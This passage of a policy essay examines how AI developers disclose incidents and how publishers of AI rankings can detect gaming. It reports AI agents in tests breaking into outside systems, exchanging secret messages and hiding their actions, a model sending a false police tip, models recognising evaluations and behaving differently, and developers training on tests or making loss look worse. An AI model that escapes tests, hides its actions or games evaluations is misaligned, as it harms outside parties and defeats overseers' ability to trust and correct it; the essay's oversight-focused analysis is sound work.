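All three Anthropic incidents occurred in tests involving an outside firm, Irregular, which Anthropic alerted on July 27. OpenAI disclosed another breach in the first week of August, and Meta disclosed one on August 5. The news site The Information had reported the Meta incident earlier that day, so Meta may have had little choice about the timing. Griffin and Metz reported in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta had learned of its incident from Irregular, which confirmed that the cause was the same testing-environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed.

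One disclosure led to others. The evidence is clearest for Anthropic, which said it looked because of OpenAI's announcement. A shared supplier and a news story probably did more to prompt Meta's disclosure than any wish to match its competitors' openness.

The table gives the dates for three of the disclosures. An incident list that recorded only the last column would omit most of what the disclosures show about the developers.

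| Incident | Happened | Developer noticed | Developer told those affected | Developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | From July 11 | July 19 | By July 21 | July 21 |
| Anthropic's three test incidents | From April | July 23–24 | July 27 | July 30 |
| Anthropic's false police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

In October, Anthropic reported several unintended actions, including a false tip to the police. During a test on randomly chosen websites, a Claude model told the Philadelphia police that it might have information about an unsolved murder. NDTV's *How Anthropic AI Bot's False Murder Tip Troubled US Cops* reported that the police had marked the tip as spam and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip, and the police heard what had happened nine days later, so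 better monitoring would have shortened the delay far more than faster reporting.

Anthropic's October report did not name the outside organisations, some of which it said had asked not to be named, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Some names came out anyway. The Philadelphia police issued a press release, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reported that a State Department official had revealed that a test model submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. A list that names every victim could discourage victims from cooperating, but naming the developer doesn't have this drawback.

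First accounts also tend to favour the developer more than later ones do. On July 30, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in how the models behave. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributed them to both. Anthropic had found that the models were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task and may have explained away evidence that the systems were real. If editors write an entry on the first day and never update it, the list will keep the company's most favourable version.

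That summer, OpenAI delayed training runs, and Anthropic paused some of its tests and training for several weeks. The failures would have justified these steps even without public disclosure. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but that effort began in April, so the July disclosures can't have caused it.

### What candour cost

OpenAI's first disclosure soon led to demands for more information. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

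Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue. At the end of September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the incident, according to Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). The group said that, to its knowledge, no AI agent had hacked it. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that the group claimed harm because it had diverted staff and money to educating people about the incident. OpenAI called the case "without merit". If courts accept the group's argument, a developer that discloses an incident could be sued by people with no direct connection to it.

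California sued OpenAI on November 16. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that the complaint drew on OpenAI's own disclosures. It also quoted the company's admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint cited an OpenAI research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

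A cautious lawyer at another developer could conclude that it is safer to investigate and publish less. OpenAI objected that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, but the state's complaint names neither.

But much of this resulted from the incident rather than from OpenAI's admission. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and California would have had a stronger case against a company that had hidden its role. The state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. The figure of 80 was higher than any OpenAI had given the public, and the state alleges that the company obstructed its investigation and discouraged staff from raising safety concerns. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* noted that AI companies had often disclosed incidents weeks or months late,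 sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

No court has ruled on the claims, and the cost could be small or very large. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations and made both of the named OpenAI entities pay for each one, the total would be $400,000. It would be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

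OpenAI continued to disclose problems after the first legal threats. On September 16 it published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to err towards openness "even when significance is uncertain". It reported further problems in October. The real test will be whether it reports an incident that nobody outside the company suspects, after the lawsuits have shown what an admission can lead to.

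### Who must report, and to whom

Most of the 2026 disclosures were voluntary. By December 2026, California and the European Union required developers of the most capable models to report certain serious incidents to officials, and New York was about to do the same.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Recipient | Public list with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | No |
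| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect on January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| EU AI Act | Duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office | No |

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary without the developers' names. A large developer that fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets more precise deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

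These laws would have missed many of the incidents described above. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents exchanged secret messages and tried to hide what they had done, so lawyers could argue over whether the Hugging Face incident qualified. The false police tip plainly did not. The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day reporting deadline, seems to fit the July incidents better.

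SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should make public about this use. It proposes that developers publish short summaries and share the sensitive details privately with regulators and trusted outsiders.

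The federal government has been less precise. On September 29, six AI companies signed a White House accord on safety policies and audits, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. After Anthropic's October report, officials announced that companies must notify affected parties and deal with security incidents. UA.News noted that the report of this requirement mentioned no way to check compliance and no penalty.

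The reporting laws are of limited help to someone compiling a public list. Officials will receive reports that the public can't see, and a California summary without names can show that incidents are becoming more common but not which developers had them. The laws could still make voluntary disclosures more honest, because a developer that has already told the state about an incident knows that a public denial could be exposed later.

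### What an incident list should record

A publisher can reduce the penalty for candour by recording in each entry whether the developer, the victim or someone else found the incident, along with the four dates in the earlier table. Readers could then distinguish a developer that found its own fault and reported it within a week from one that confirmed a newspaper story.

The list should also show how many runs each developer reviewed. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. California's figure of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI doesn't include the number of runs reviewed, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI's models misbehave more often or OpenAI checked more runs.

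In the invented example, Norvik's entry could read "reviewed 300 million tasks, found 30 incidents, published 24". Corvane's would read "3 incidents known, no review published". Readers would no longer be comparing 24 with 3, and they could ask Norvik about the six incidents it had not published. Corvane would lose the benefit of the doubt that Dye described, because readers could see that it had published no review.

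A developer could lie about its review, so someone else has to check it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as its own employees have. The evaluation group METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks testing how the company monitors its agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the July incident, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

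The OpenAI visit also showed the limits of a short investigation. The evaluators could not query the main model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments instead, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information from the report, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host such evaluators. Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its AI safety law.

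Near misses should be handled separately from public incident lists. An engineer who notices that an agent almost escaped from a test has little reason to report it for a list that identifies the company, and the company's lawyers could reasonably object. A neutral body could collect such reports confidentially, remove the names and warn every developer about the fault, as NASA does for airlines. In the summer of 2026, such a body could have warned every company that used Irregular's tests as soon as the first company found the problem.

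Developers would probably also want some protection from penalties. A government could offer it on terms like the FAA's, for prompt reports of accidental failures that harmed nobody. Incidents that affected outsiders, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, would not qualify and should appear on the public list under the developer's name.

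## Checking for gaming and false reporting

A company can look safer than it is by withholding incidents, choosing what the publisher measures, preparing only for the test, supplying false figures, damaging a competitor's score or putting pressure on the publisher. Hospitals, carmakers, universities and governments have done most of these things, and a publisher of AI rankings or incident lists can copy the methods used to catch them.

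### Choosing easier cases

The heart-surgery report cards that appealed to surgeons' professional pride also gave them a reason to avoid the sickest patients. The states adjusted each surgeon's death rate for how ill the patients had been, but surgeons can see things in a patient that aren't recorded in any database.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 180 routine patients, each with a 2% risk of death, and 20 severely ill ones. The state's formula assigns the severely ill patients a 10% risk, but the surgeon can tell it is really 15%. The formula predicts 3.6 + 2 = 5.6 deaths, while the surgeon can expect 3.6 + 3 = 6.6, which is 18% more. Turning the 20 away would make the surgeon's expected result exactly average without saving anyone. If a quarter of those 20 die without surgery, there will be five deaths among them instead of the expected three, so the report card will have led to two additional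 deaths.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for gaming of surgeons' report cards in New York and Pennsylvania. They cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. To find out what happened to patients, they followed elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not a surgeon operated on them. People go to hospital for heart attacks whatever surgeons prefer, so surgeons could not change this group by turning patients away. They compared trends among these patients in the two states with trends elsewhere.

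One good effect was that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*. But surgeons shifted bypass operations towards healthier patients, and a University of Bristol summary adds that hospitals gave severely ill patients less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, "at least in the short run".

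Other researchers had found large benefits. Peterson and colleagues (1998) reported that deaths after bypass surgery among elderly patients fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. Dranove and colleagues reply that deaths among surgery patients can fall simply because surgeons operate on healthier people. But the systematic review *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* describes Dranove and colleagues' own evidence of harm, a 0.45 percentage point increase in mortality, as statistically marginal. The review also covers a study of a reporting scheme in Cleveland, where mortality fell at the same rate as in the rest of the state.

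The evidence that doctors avoid risky patients is stronger than the evidence that report cards increased deaths overall. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* reports that in American states with public reporting, heart attack patients whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood are less likely to have a blocked artery opened. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) found modest improvements in some outcomes, but also found that doctors avoided risky patients.

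A publisher of AI rankings can adapt the method of following everyone who could have been a patient by testing all of a developer's models and weighting the results by use. A developer would like the publisher to test its flagship model, but most of its customers may use a cheaper one. Suppose the flagship cheats on 2% of tasks and handles a tenth of the company's traffic, while the cheaper model cheats on 20% and handles the rest. Customers would then encounter cheating on 18.2% of their tasks. If the developer won't reveal how much people use each model, the publisher can show the developer's worst result next to its best. Arena's private testing, where a developer could try many variants and publish one, similarly requires the publisher to count every variant the developer entered.

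Tasks that a model declines need a similar rule. If the publisher leaves them out of the total, a model can improve its score by declining the difficult ones.

### Improving only what is tested

In 2012 the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States introduced a test in which the driver's-side front corner of a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. Many carmakers strengthened their cars to pass it. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had the top rating for protecting the driver. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned the top rating for protecting the passenger, and the Toyota RAV4 would have earned the lowest. Some manufacturers had reinforced the driver's side more than the passenger's side.

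The institute began to rate the passenger's side in 2017, and ten of the first 13 midsize cars got the top rating. The SUVs were a different kind of car, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much carmakers improved in a year. But the episode shows that a small change to a test can reveal this kind of gaming. The institute kept the same barrier and speed and changed only the side it tested.

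For an AI safety test, the equivalent is a set of secret questions on the same subjects as the public ones. In the earlier example, Corvane trained its model on a public test until it refused 450 of 500 harmful requests, but it refused only 350 of 500 new ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 5 percentage points with samples of that size, so a gap of 20 is conclusive evidence that the two sets differ. With only 50 secret questions, chance could produce a gap of about 13 points, so the publisher would miss milder gaming.

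A gap doesn't prove that Corvane trained on the test, because the secret questions may just be harder. The publisher should subtract the gap for models that could not have trained on the public questions, such as those that came out before the test did:

excess gap = (Corvane's public score − its secret score) − (older models' public score − their secret score)

If the older models also do 15 points worse on the secret questions, Corvane's excess is only 5.

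Secret questions don't stay secret for long, because a publisher that tests a closed model through the developer's own service sends the questions to the developer's computers. A developer that recognises the publisher's account could train on the questions or apply stricter filters to that account. To guard against this, the publisher can repeat part of the test on the same day from an ordinary customer account, and retire questions after a few rounds. If the service suspends the customer account for asking about weapons, the publisher should record this as a safeguard that worked.

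A model may recognise a test without any help from its developer. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its models get better at this with each generation. The researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of the tests, but only 5% to 24% of the real cases.

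All six models did worse, not better, when they suspected a test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Many had misunderstood the test's purpose. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick.

The tests were only roughly matched to real cases, and six models are a small sample. But the result is a good reason not to treat every difference between a test and ordinary use as cheating. A publisher relying on the test alone would have made these models look worse than they were.

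### Supplying false data

American factories report their own emissions to the Toxics Release Inventory. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) checked these reports partly by comparing them with concentrations that government monitors had measured in the air. For lead and nitric acid, the plants had reported large reductions that did not appear in the monitoring data.

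The other check used Benford's law, which describes the first digits of numbers that vary widely in size. The share of such numbers that begin with the digit *d* is about log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not follow Benford's law.

Neither check proves that anyone lied. Plants may estimate emissions instead of measuring them, and a monitor also picks up pollution from elsewhere. But the two methods have different weaknesses, so it is more worrying when both point to the same chemicals.

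Comparing AI developers' claims with an independent source is far more useful than checking the digits in their reported numbers. An index of a hundred yes-or-no indicators has no suitable digits to check, and refusal rates between 0% and 100% do not vary widely enough to follow Benford's law.

People can use ordinary records to check reported figures, as a case at Columbia University shows. Columbia reached second place in the *U.S. News* ranking of American universities in 2021. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, doubted the figures behind the ranking and published *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (2022). Columbia had told the magazine that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus counted the classes in the university's online directory and estimated that the true share was between 63% and 67%.

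*U.S. News* removed Columbia from the ranking that July. In September the university admitted that it had used outdated or incorrect methods and put the figure at about 57%. The magazine then ranked Columbia 18th. Columbia's directory was meant to help students choose courses, so nobody had prepared it with the ranking in mind.

AI developers also leave records that can be used to check their claims. If a company says it applies a safeguard to every customer, a publisher can buy an account and test it. If a developer promises a safety report with each major release, the release and report dates show whether it kept the promise. Court filings, job advertisements and the terms offered to business customers can all contradict a survey answer.

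A small publisher can't check every answer, but random checks can still catch a good deal of false reporting. Suppose a company has falsified five of its 100 answers. A publisher that checks ten at random has a 42% chance of finding at least one false answer, and checking 25 raises this to 77%. The publisher should announce that it will make these checks but not which answers it will check. It can also publish the answers in full, as the Future of Life Institute does, so that the company's own staff can spot false ones, just as a Columbia professor noticed what the magazine had missed.

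### Cheating and sabotage between competitors

In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) ran a laboratory experiment in which people worked for a fixed wage. On average, they worked harder when they learned their rank, like the Oxford students who cared about coming first or last. But the participants in this experiment could also pay to inflate their own results or damage someone else's. Some did both, though a better rank earned them no money. Performance fell sharply when sabotage was possible.

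Giving people a group identity discouraged sabotage between peers, but it also increased rivalry within the group. An industry body might therefore reduce hostility between AI developers without making them report their scores more honestly.

The experimenters could see every act of cheating because they had set up the means of cheating, but a publisher has to look for signs of it. A developer could pay people to vote against a rival's model in a ranking based on votes. It could also send dozens of reports about a rival's product, and none about its own, to an incident list that accepts reports from anyone. Editors can require evidence for each report, group reports of the same event and keep a private record of who sent them. If a few new accounts supply most of the complaints about one developer, editors should check those complaints before adding them.

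A sudden burst of complaints may also be genuine. Users of the flattering version of GPT-4o posted many examples within days because the fault was real. An editor who automatically discarded such bursts would lose some of the most useful reports.

### Pressure on the publisher

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments advertised their ranks and changed laws to improve their ranking. They also had influence over the bank because they own it.

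A draft of the World Bank's 2018 Doing Business report ranked China 85th, down from 78th. The bank was asking its member governments for more capital at the time. In September 2021, WilmerHale, a law firm the bank had hired to investigate, reported that staff had reworked China's data under pressure from senior managers, and that China had returned to 78th. The bank discontinued Doing Business that month. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive when the changes were made, disputed WilmerHale's account of her role. By then she headed the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the matter and kept her in post.

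Readers could not have spotted the change because they never saw the draft. The bank began its review after staff reported irregularities internally in 2020. A publisher that grades AI companies on whistleblowing should therefore give its own staff a safe way to report pressure.

The publisher of a ranking should set the scoring rules before it has any results, and keep a dated copy of the draft scores. Developers often have good reasons to ask for corrections, as they did with the transparency index. The publisher can record each change with the evidence for it, and ask an outsider to recalculate the final scores from the raw data. If developers who are the publisher's customers or donors gain more from these changes than other developers do, someone independent should review the changes.

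Conflicts of interest are common among publishers of AI rankings. Arena earns its money from the laboratories it ranks, much as the World Bank sold governments advice on improving their *Doing Business* scores. Gray Swan is working on new safety tests with NVIDIA, whose models it also ranks. Even so, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did badly again on the test for prompt injection, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material that an AI system reads. According to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*, these attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nemotron, compared with 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

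When a publisher gives a bad score to a company it partners with, this suggests that the scoring is fair, but it doesn't show that the tests were chosen fairly. A partner could persuade the publisher to leave out a risk altogether, and the published scores would not show it. The publisher can guard against this by listing the tests it rejected, with its reasons, and stating what share of its income comes from each company it ranks.

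### Perplexity as a public yardstick

Most of these examples involve someone trying to raise a score, but in November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that developers might want to do badly on.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage of training in which it learns from a huge collection of documents. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss:

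loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the company's recent models.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on November 30. One attraction is that ordinary capability tests become less useful as models improve. Those used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had become too easy by GPT-4, but loss was still informative.

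In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), his reply of December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises them: loss misses progress from later training, developers can easily make it look worse, and limiting it could push them towards riskier methods.

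The second drawback matters most for gaming. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a longer Chinese report, explains several ways developers could worsen the measured loss without weakening the finished model. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining, and could do this differently. They could also add other goals to the training, or let the format of the test text drift away from what the model has learned.

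Making a model's loss look worse would cost a developer almost nothing, because customers pay for capable products rather than for a low loss. To look weak on a broad test of the finished model, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result, and auditors would find the lie more easily.

That argument is convincing for models on the market, but less so for models that a developer uses only internally. No customer would complain if the developer submitted a weakened copy for testing and gave its own researchers the full version. An evaluator working inside the company would have to confirm that the tested model was the same one the researchers were using.

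Loss can also mislead when nobody is gaming it. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks well. This can make the model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The table uses OpenAI's losses and scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many capability tests.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
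|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss does not capture advances in reasoning, and his proposal included other measurements. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much weight to give loss.

Kaplan's third drawback has weaker support. If developers could not improve pretraining, they might rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Across Anthropic's four most recent models, misbehaviour scores in its automated audits fell from 3.19 to 2.67 as pretraining became stronger. But the model with the lowest score was also the most likely to recognise a test, so it may have behaved better only because it noticed the audit. 机器之心 notes that Kaplan calls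 this evidence preliminary.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in which test the industry adopts. Anthropic runs the index in the table, and it tests its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public configuration. An outside group should choose the test and run every model under the same conditions.

Comparing losses between companies is harder still. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores change with the test data and with the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 characters. One divides them into 250 tokens with a loss of 0.80 each, and the other into 200 tokens with a loss of 1.00 each. Both losses total 200, so the models predict the text equally well, although the first appears 20% better. Dividing the total by the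 number of characters removes this difference.

A second source can help to show whether a surprising trend is real. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. The philosopher Toby Ord was reportedly concerned that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Anthropic's curve, which uses different data, also became much steeper in 2026. This makes a simple measurement error at OpenAI less likely, though the two companies' losses are on different scales.

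No developer has yet had to meet a perplexity limit, so no one has gamed one. An agreement could still guard against gaming by requiring developers to keep their training records, and by requiring tests of each finished model as well as measurements of its loss.

### A list of checks

Publishers can use unusual results to decide where to look, but most warning signs can have an innocent cause. For each check, the table lists one such cause to rule out.

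| Possible problem | Check | Warning sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer offers only its best model | Test every model on sale | The most-used model does much worse | It is an older model due for replacement |
| The model has learned the test | Add secret questions | It loses more points on them than other models do | The new questions cover a subject it handles badly |
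| The developer recognises the tester | Repeat the test from an ordinary account | The ordinary account gets less safe answers | The developer updated the model between the tests |
| A document is false | Compare it with records made for another purpose | The figures disagree | They cover different dates or use different definitions |
| A competitor is sabotaging a score | Look at who sent the votes or reports | A few new accounts sent most of them | A real fault affected many people at once |
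| Somebody has influenced the publisher | Have an outsider compare draft and final scores | Customers' scores rise more than others' | Customers supplied better evidence |
| The developer wants to look less capable | Test the finished model and inspect training records | It is much stronger than its loss suggests | Later training improved it |

If the warning sign remains, the publisher can warn the developer privately and retest with questions it has kept back. If the second result confirms the first, it can publish the lower score with both sets of results. It doesn't need to accuse anyone of cheating, since a score can be wrong without anyone intending it. But if a developer knowingly supplied false information, the publisher should mark the developer's other unverified answers as unreliable until someone has checked them.

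## Measuring whether safety effort rose

Even a score that accurately reflects safety effort can rise for reasons unrelated to the ranking. A new law may require a developer to test its models, or a serious incident may prompt its directors to hire safety staff. To measure the effect of publication, a publisher has to estimate what developers would have done without it. The publisher can compare changes at ranked and unranked companies, compare cases just above and below a cutoff for publication, or set release dates at random.

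### Comparing changes before and after

The mine safety study used the first method. A long dispute about restaurant hygiene shows how easily it can go wrong.

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. The county responded by issuing grade cards after health inspections, starting on January 16, 1998, for restaurants to display in their windows. Average inspection scores rose from about 75% to 90%, but this could be because inspectors became more lenient. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) therefore looked at hospital stays.

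Jin and Leslie used two comparison groups, the rest of California and hospital stays for digestive illnesses unrelated to food. In 1998, stays for food-related illnesses fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of the state. Stays for other digestive illnesses in Los Angeles rose by 2.9%. Using data from 1995 to 1999, they estimated that the cards had cut food-related stays by about 20%.

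This became one of the best-known successes of public disclosure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found it cited in 61% of the debates they identified about adopting restaurant grades. They reproduced the result from the same hospital records, but then found two problems with it.

The first was the comparison with the rest of California. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California, but not Northern California, in the mid-1990s, mainly because of contamination at a single egg ranch. As the outbreak subsided, illness was already falling across the south when Los Angeles introduced its restaurant grade cards, and data that began in 1995 missed the peak. The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and in neighbouring Orange County,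 which did not grade restaurants.

| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there can't be one. They applied the original model to the other southern counties as if these had introduced cards in 1998, although none had changed its grading policy. The estimated effect was about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

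The second problem was that the model used a single trend for food-related and other digestive illnesses outside Los Angeles. In both Los Angeles and the other southern counties, food-related stays fell by about 17% while other digestive stays rose by 8% or 9%. The model averaged the two trends in the other counties into a single fall of about 5%. Compared with that average, Los Angeles seemed to have unusually few food-related stays and unusually many other digestive stays. Both gaps went into the estimated effect of the cards, which came to a reduction of about 24%. When Ho and colleagues gave each kind of illness its own trend, the effect disappeared.

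Correcting the model while keeping the rest of California as the comparison group reduced the estimated effect of compulsory cards from about 27% to 18%. Removing the remaining effect required a better comparison group.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that hospital stays had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They agreed that stays had not fallen significantly relative to the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene there too.

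*Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) gives good reasons to doubt this. Inspectors visited each of the more than 20,000 restaurants only once or twice a year, so the benefits should have appeared gradually and in Los Angeles first. Instead, the model showed an equally large effect across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998, which the outbreak explains much more simply.

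This doesn't prove that the cards had no effect. Los Angeles had only 309 to 431 food-related hospital stays a year by Jin and Leslie's definition, so a few outbreaks could hide a real improvement. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in a summary that better designs could miss even a substantial effect. Some evidence from New York City also favours grades. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) found that after the city introduced letter grades, its salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. But that comparison would also mislead if something else had changed in the city at the same time.

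To use this method for AI developers, a publisher would need similar companies that it had not ranked and several years of data from before the first edition. Publishers often start an index when public concern is high, much as Los Angeles acted after the television report, so developers may improve because of that concern rather than the index.

A publisher can use the companies it plans to add to its ranking as a comparison group. The Future of Life Institute added Mistral to its index in July 2026. If it had privately collected the same information about Mistral for the earlier editions, it could have compared Mistral's progress with that of the companies it was already grading. One company is a weak comparison group, but a publisher that plans to add five could start collecting data on all of them now. It could also run a placebo test by checking whether the ranked companies had already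 pulled ahead of the comparison companies before the first edition.

### Using a cutoff for publication

The study of workplace press releases relied on the fact that the safety agency publicised only fines above a certain amount. Websites can create similar cutoffs. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, in which a warning appeared only for restaurants with hygiene scores below a threshold. The warning cut customers' intentions to buy by 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to get a second.

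A company index is badly suited to this method. Only one or two of nine companies are likely to fall close to any cutoff, and they may differ in many other ways. Faults are more promising because an auditor can find hundreds of them.

Suppose an auditor finds 300 faults that let users get around the safeguards of various models, and an outsider scores each fault for severity from 0 to 100. The auditor reports every fault to the model's developer, but names the developer publicly only if the score is 70 or more. Faults that score 68 and 72 are about equally serious, so if developers fix far more of those just above the cutoff than just below it, publicity is the likely reason.

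The auditor must fix the cutoff before seeing the severity scores and keep it secret from developers. Otherwise, if the cutoff were 70, a developer could argue a fault's score down from 71 to 69 to avoid publication. The method will also exaggerate the benefit of publicity if engineers drop the unpublished faults to work on the published ones, and a larger sample won't correct this.

### Setting release dates at random

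In a stepped-wedge trial, every company eventually receives the same treatment, but chance decides the order. A publisher that uses this design doesn't have to guess which companies are comparable or leave any out. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, say it is particularly suitable when people expect a measure to do more good than harm, or when the measure can't be introduced everywhere at once.

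King County, which includes Seattle, tested its restaurant grades this way in 2017, in a trial described in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020). Political pressure meant that the whole county had to have grades that year, so the researchers randomised the order in which four regions received them. They first designed the regions to have similar histories of food poisoning. In simulations, these regions gave them an 89% chance of detecting a 20% fall in illness, compared with 33% for existing administrative regions.

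The grades had no detectable effect on health. Reported illnesses rose by 14%, which could easily be due to chance, and at best the data were consistent with a fall of about 7%.

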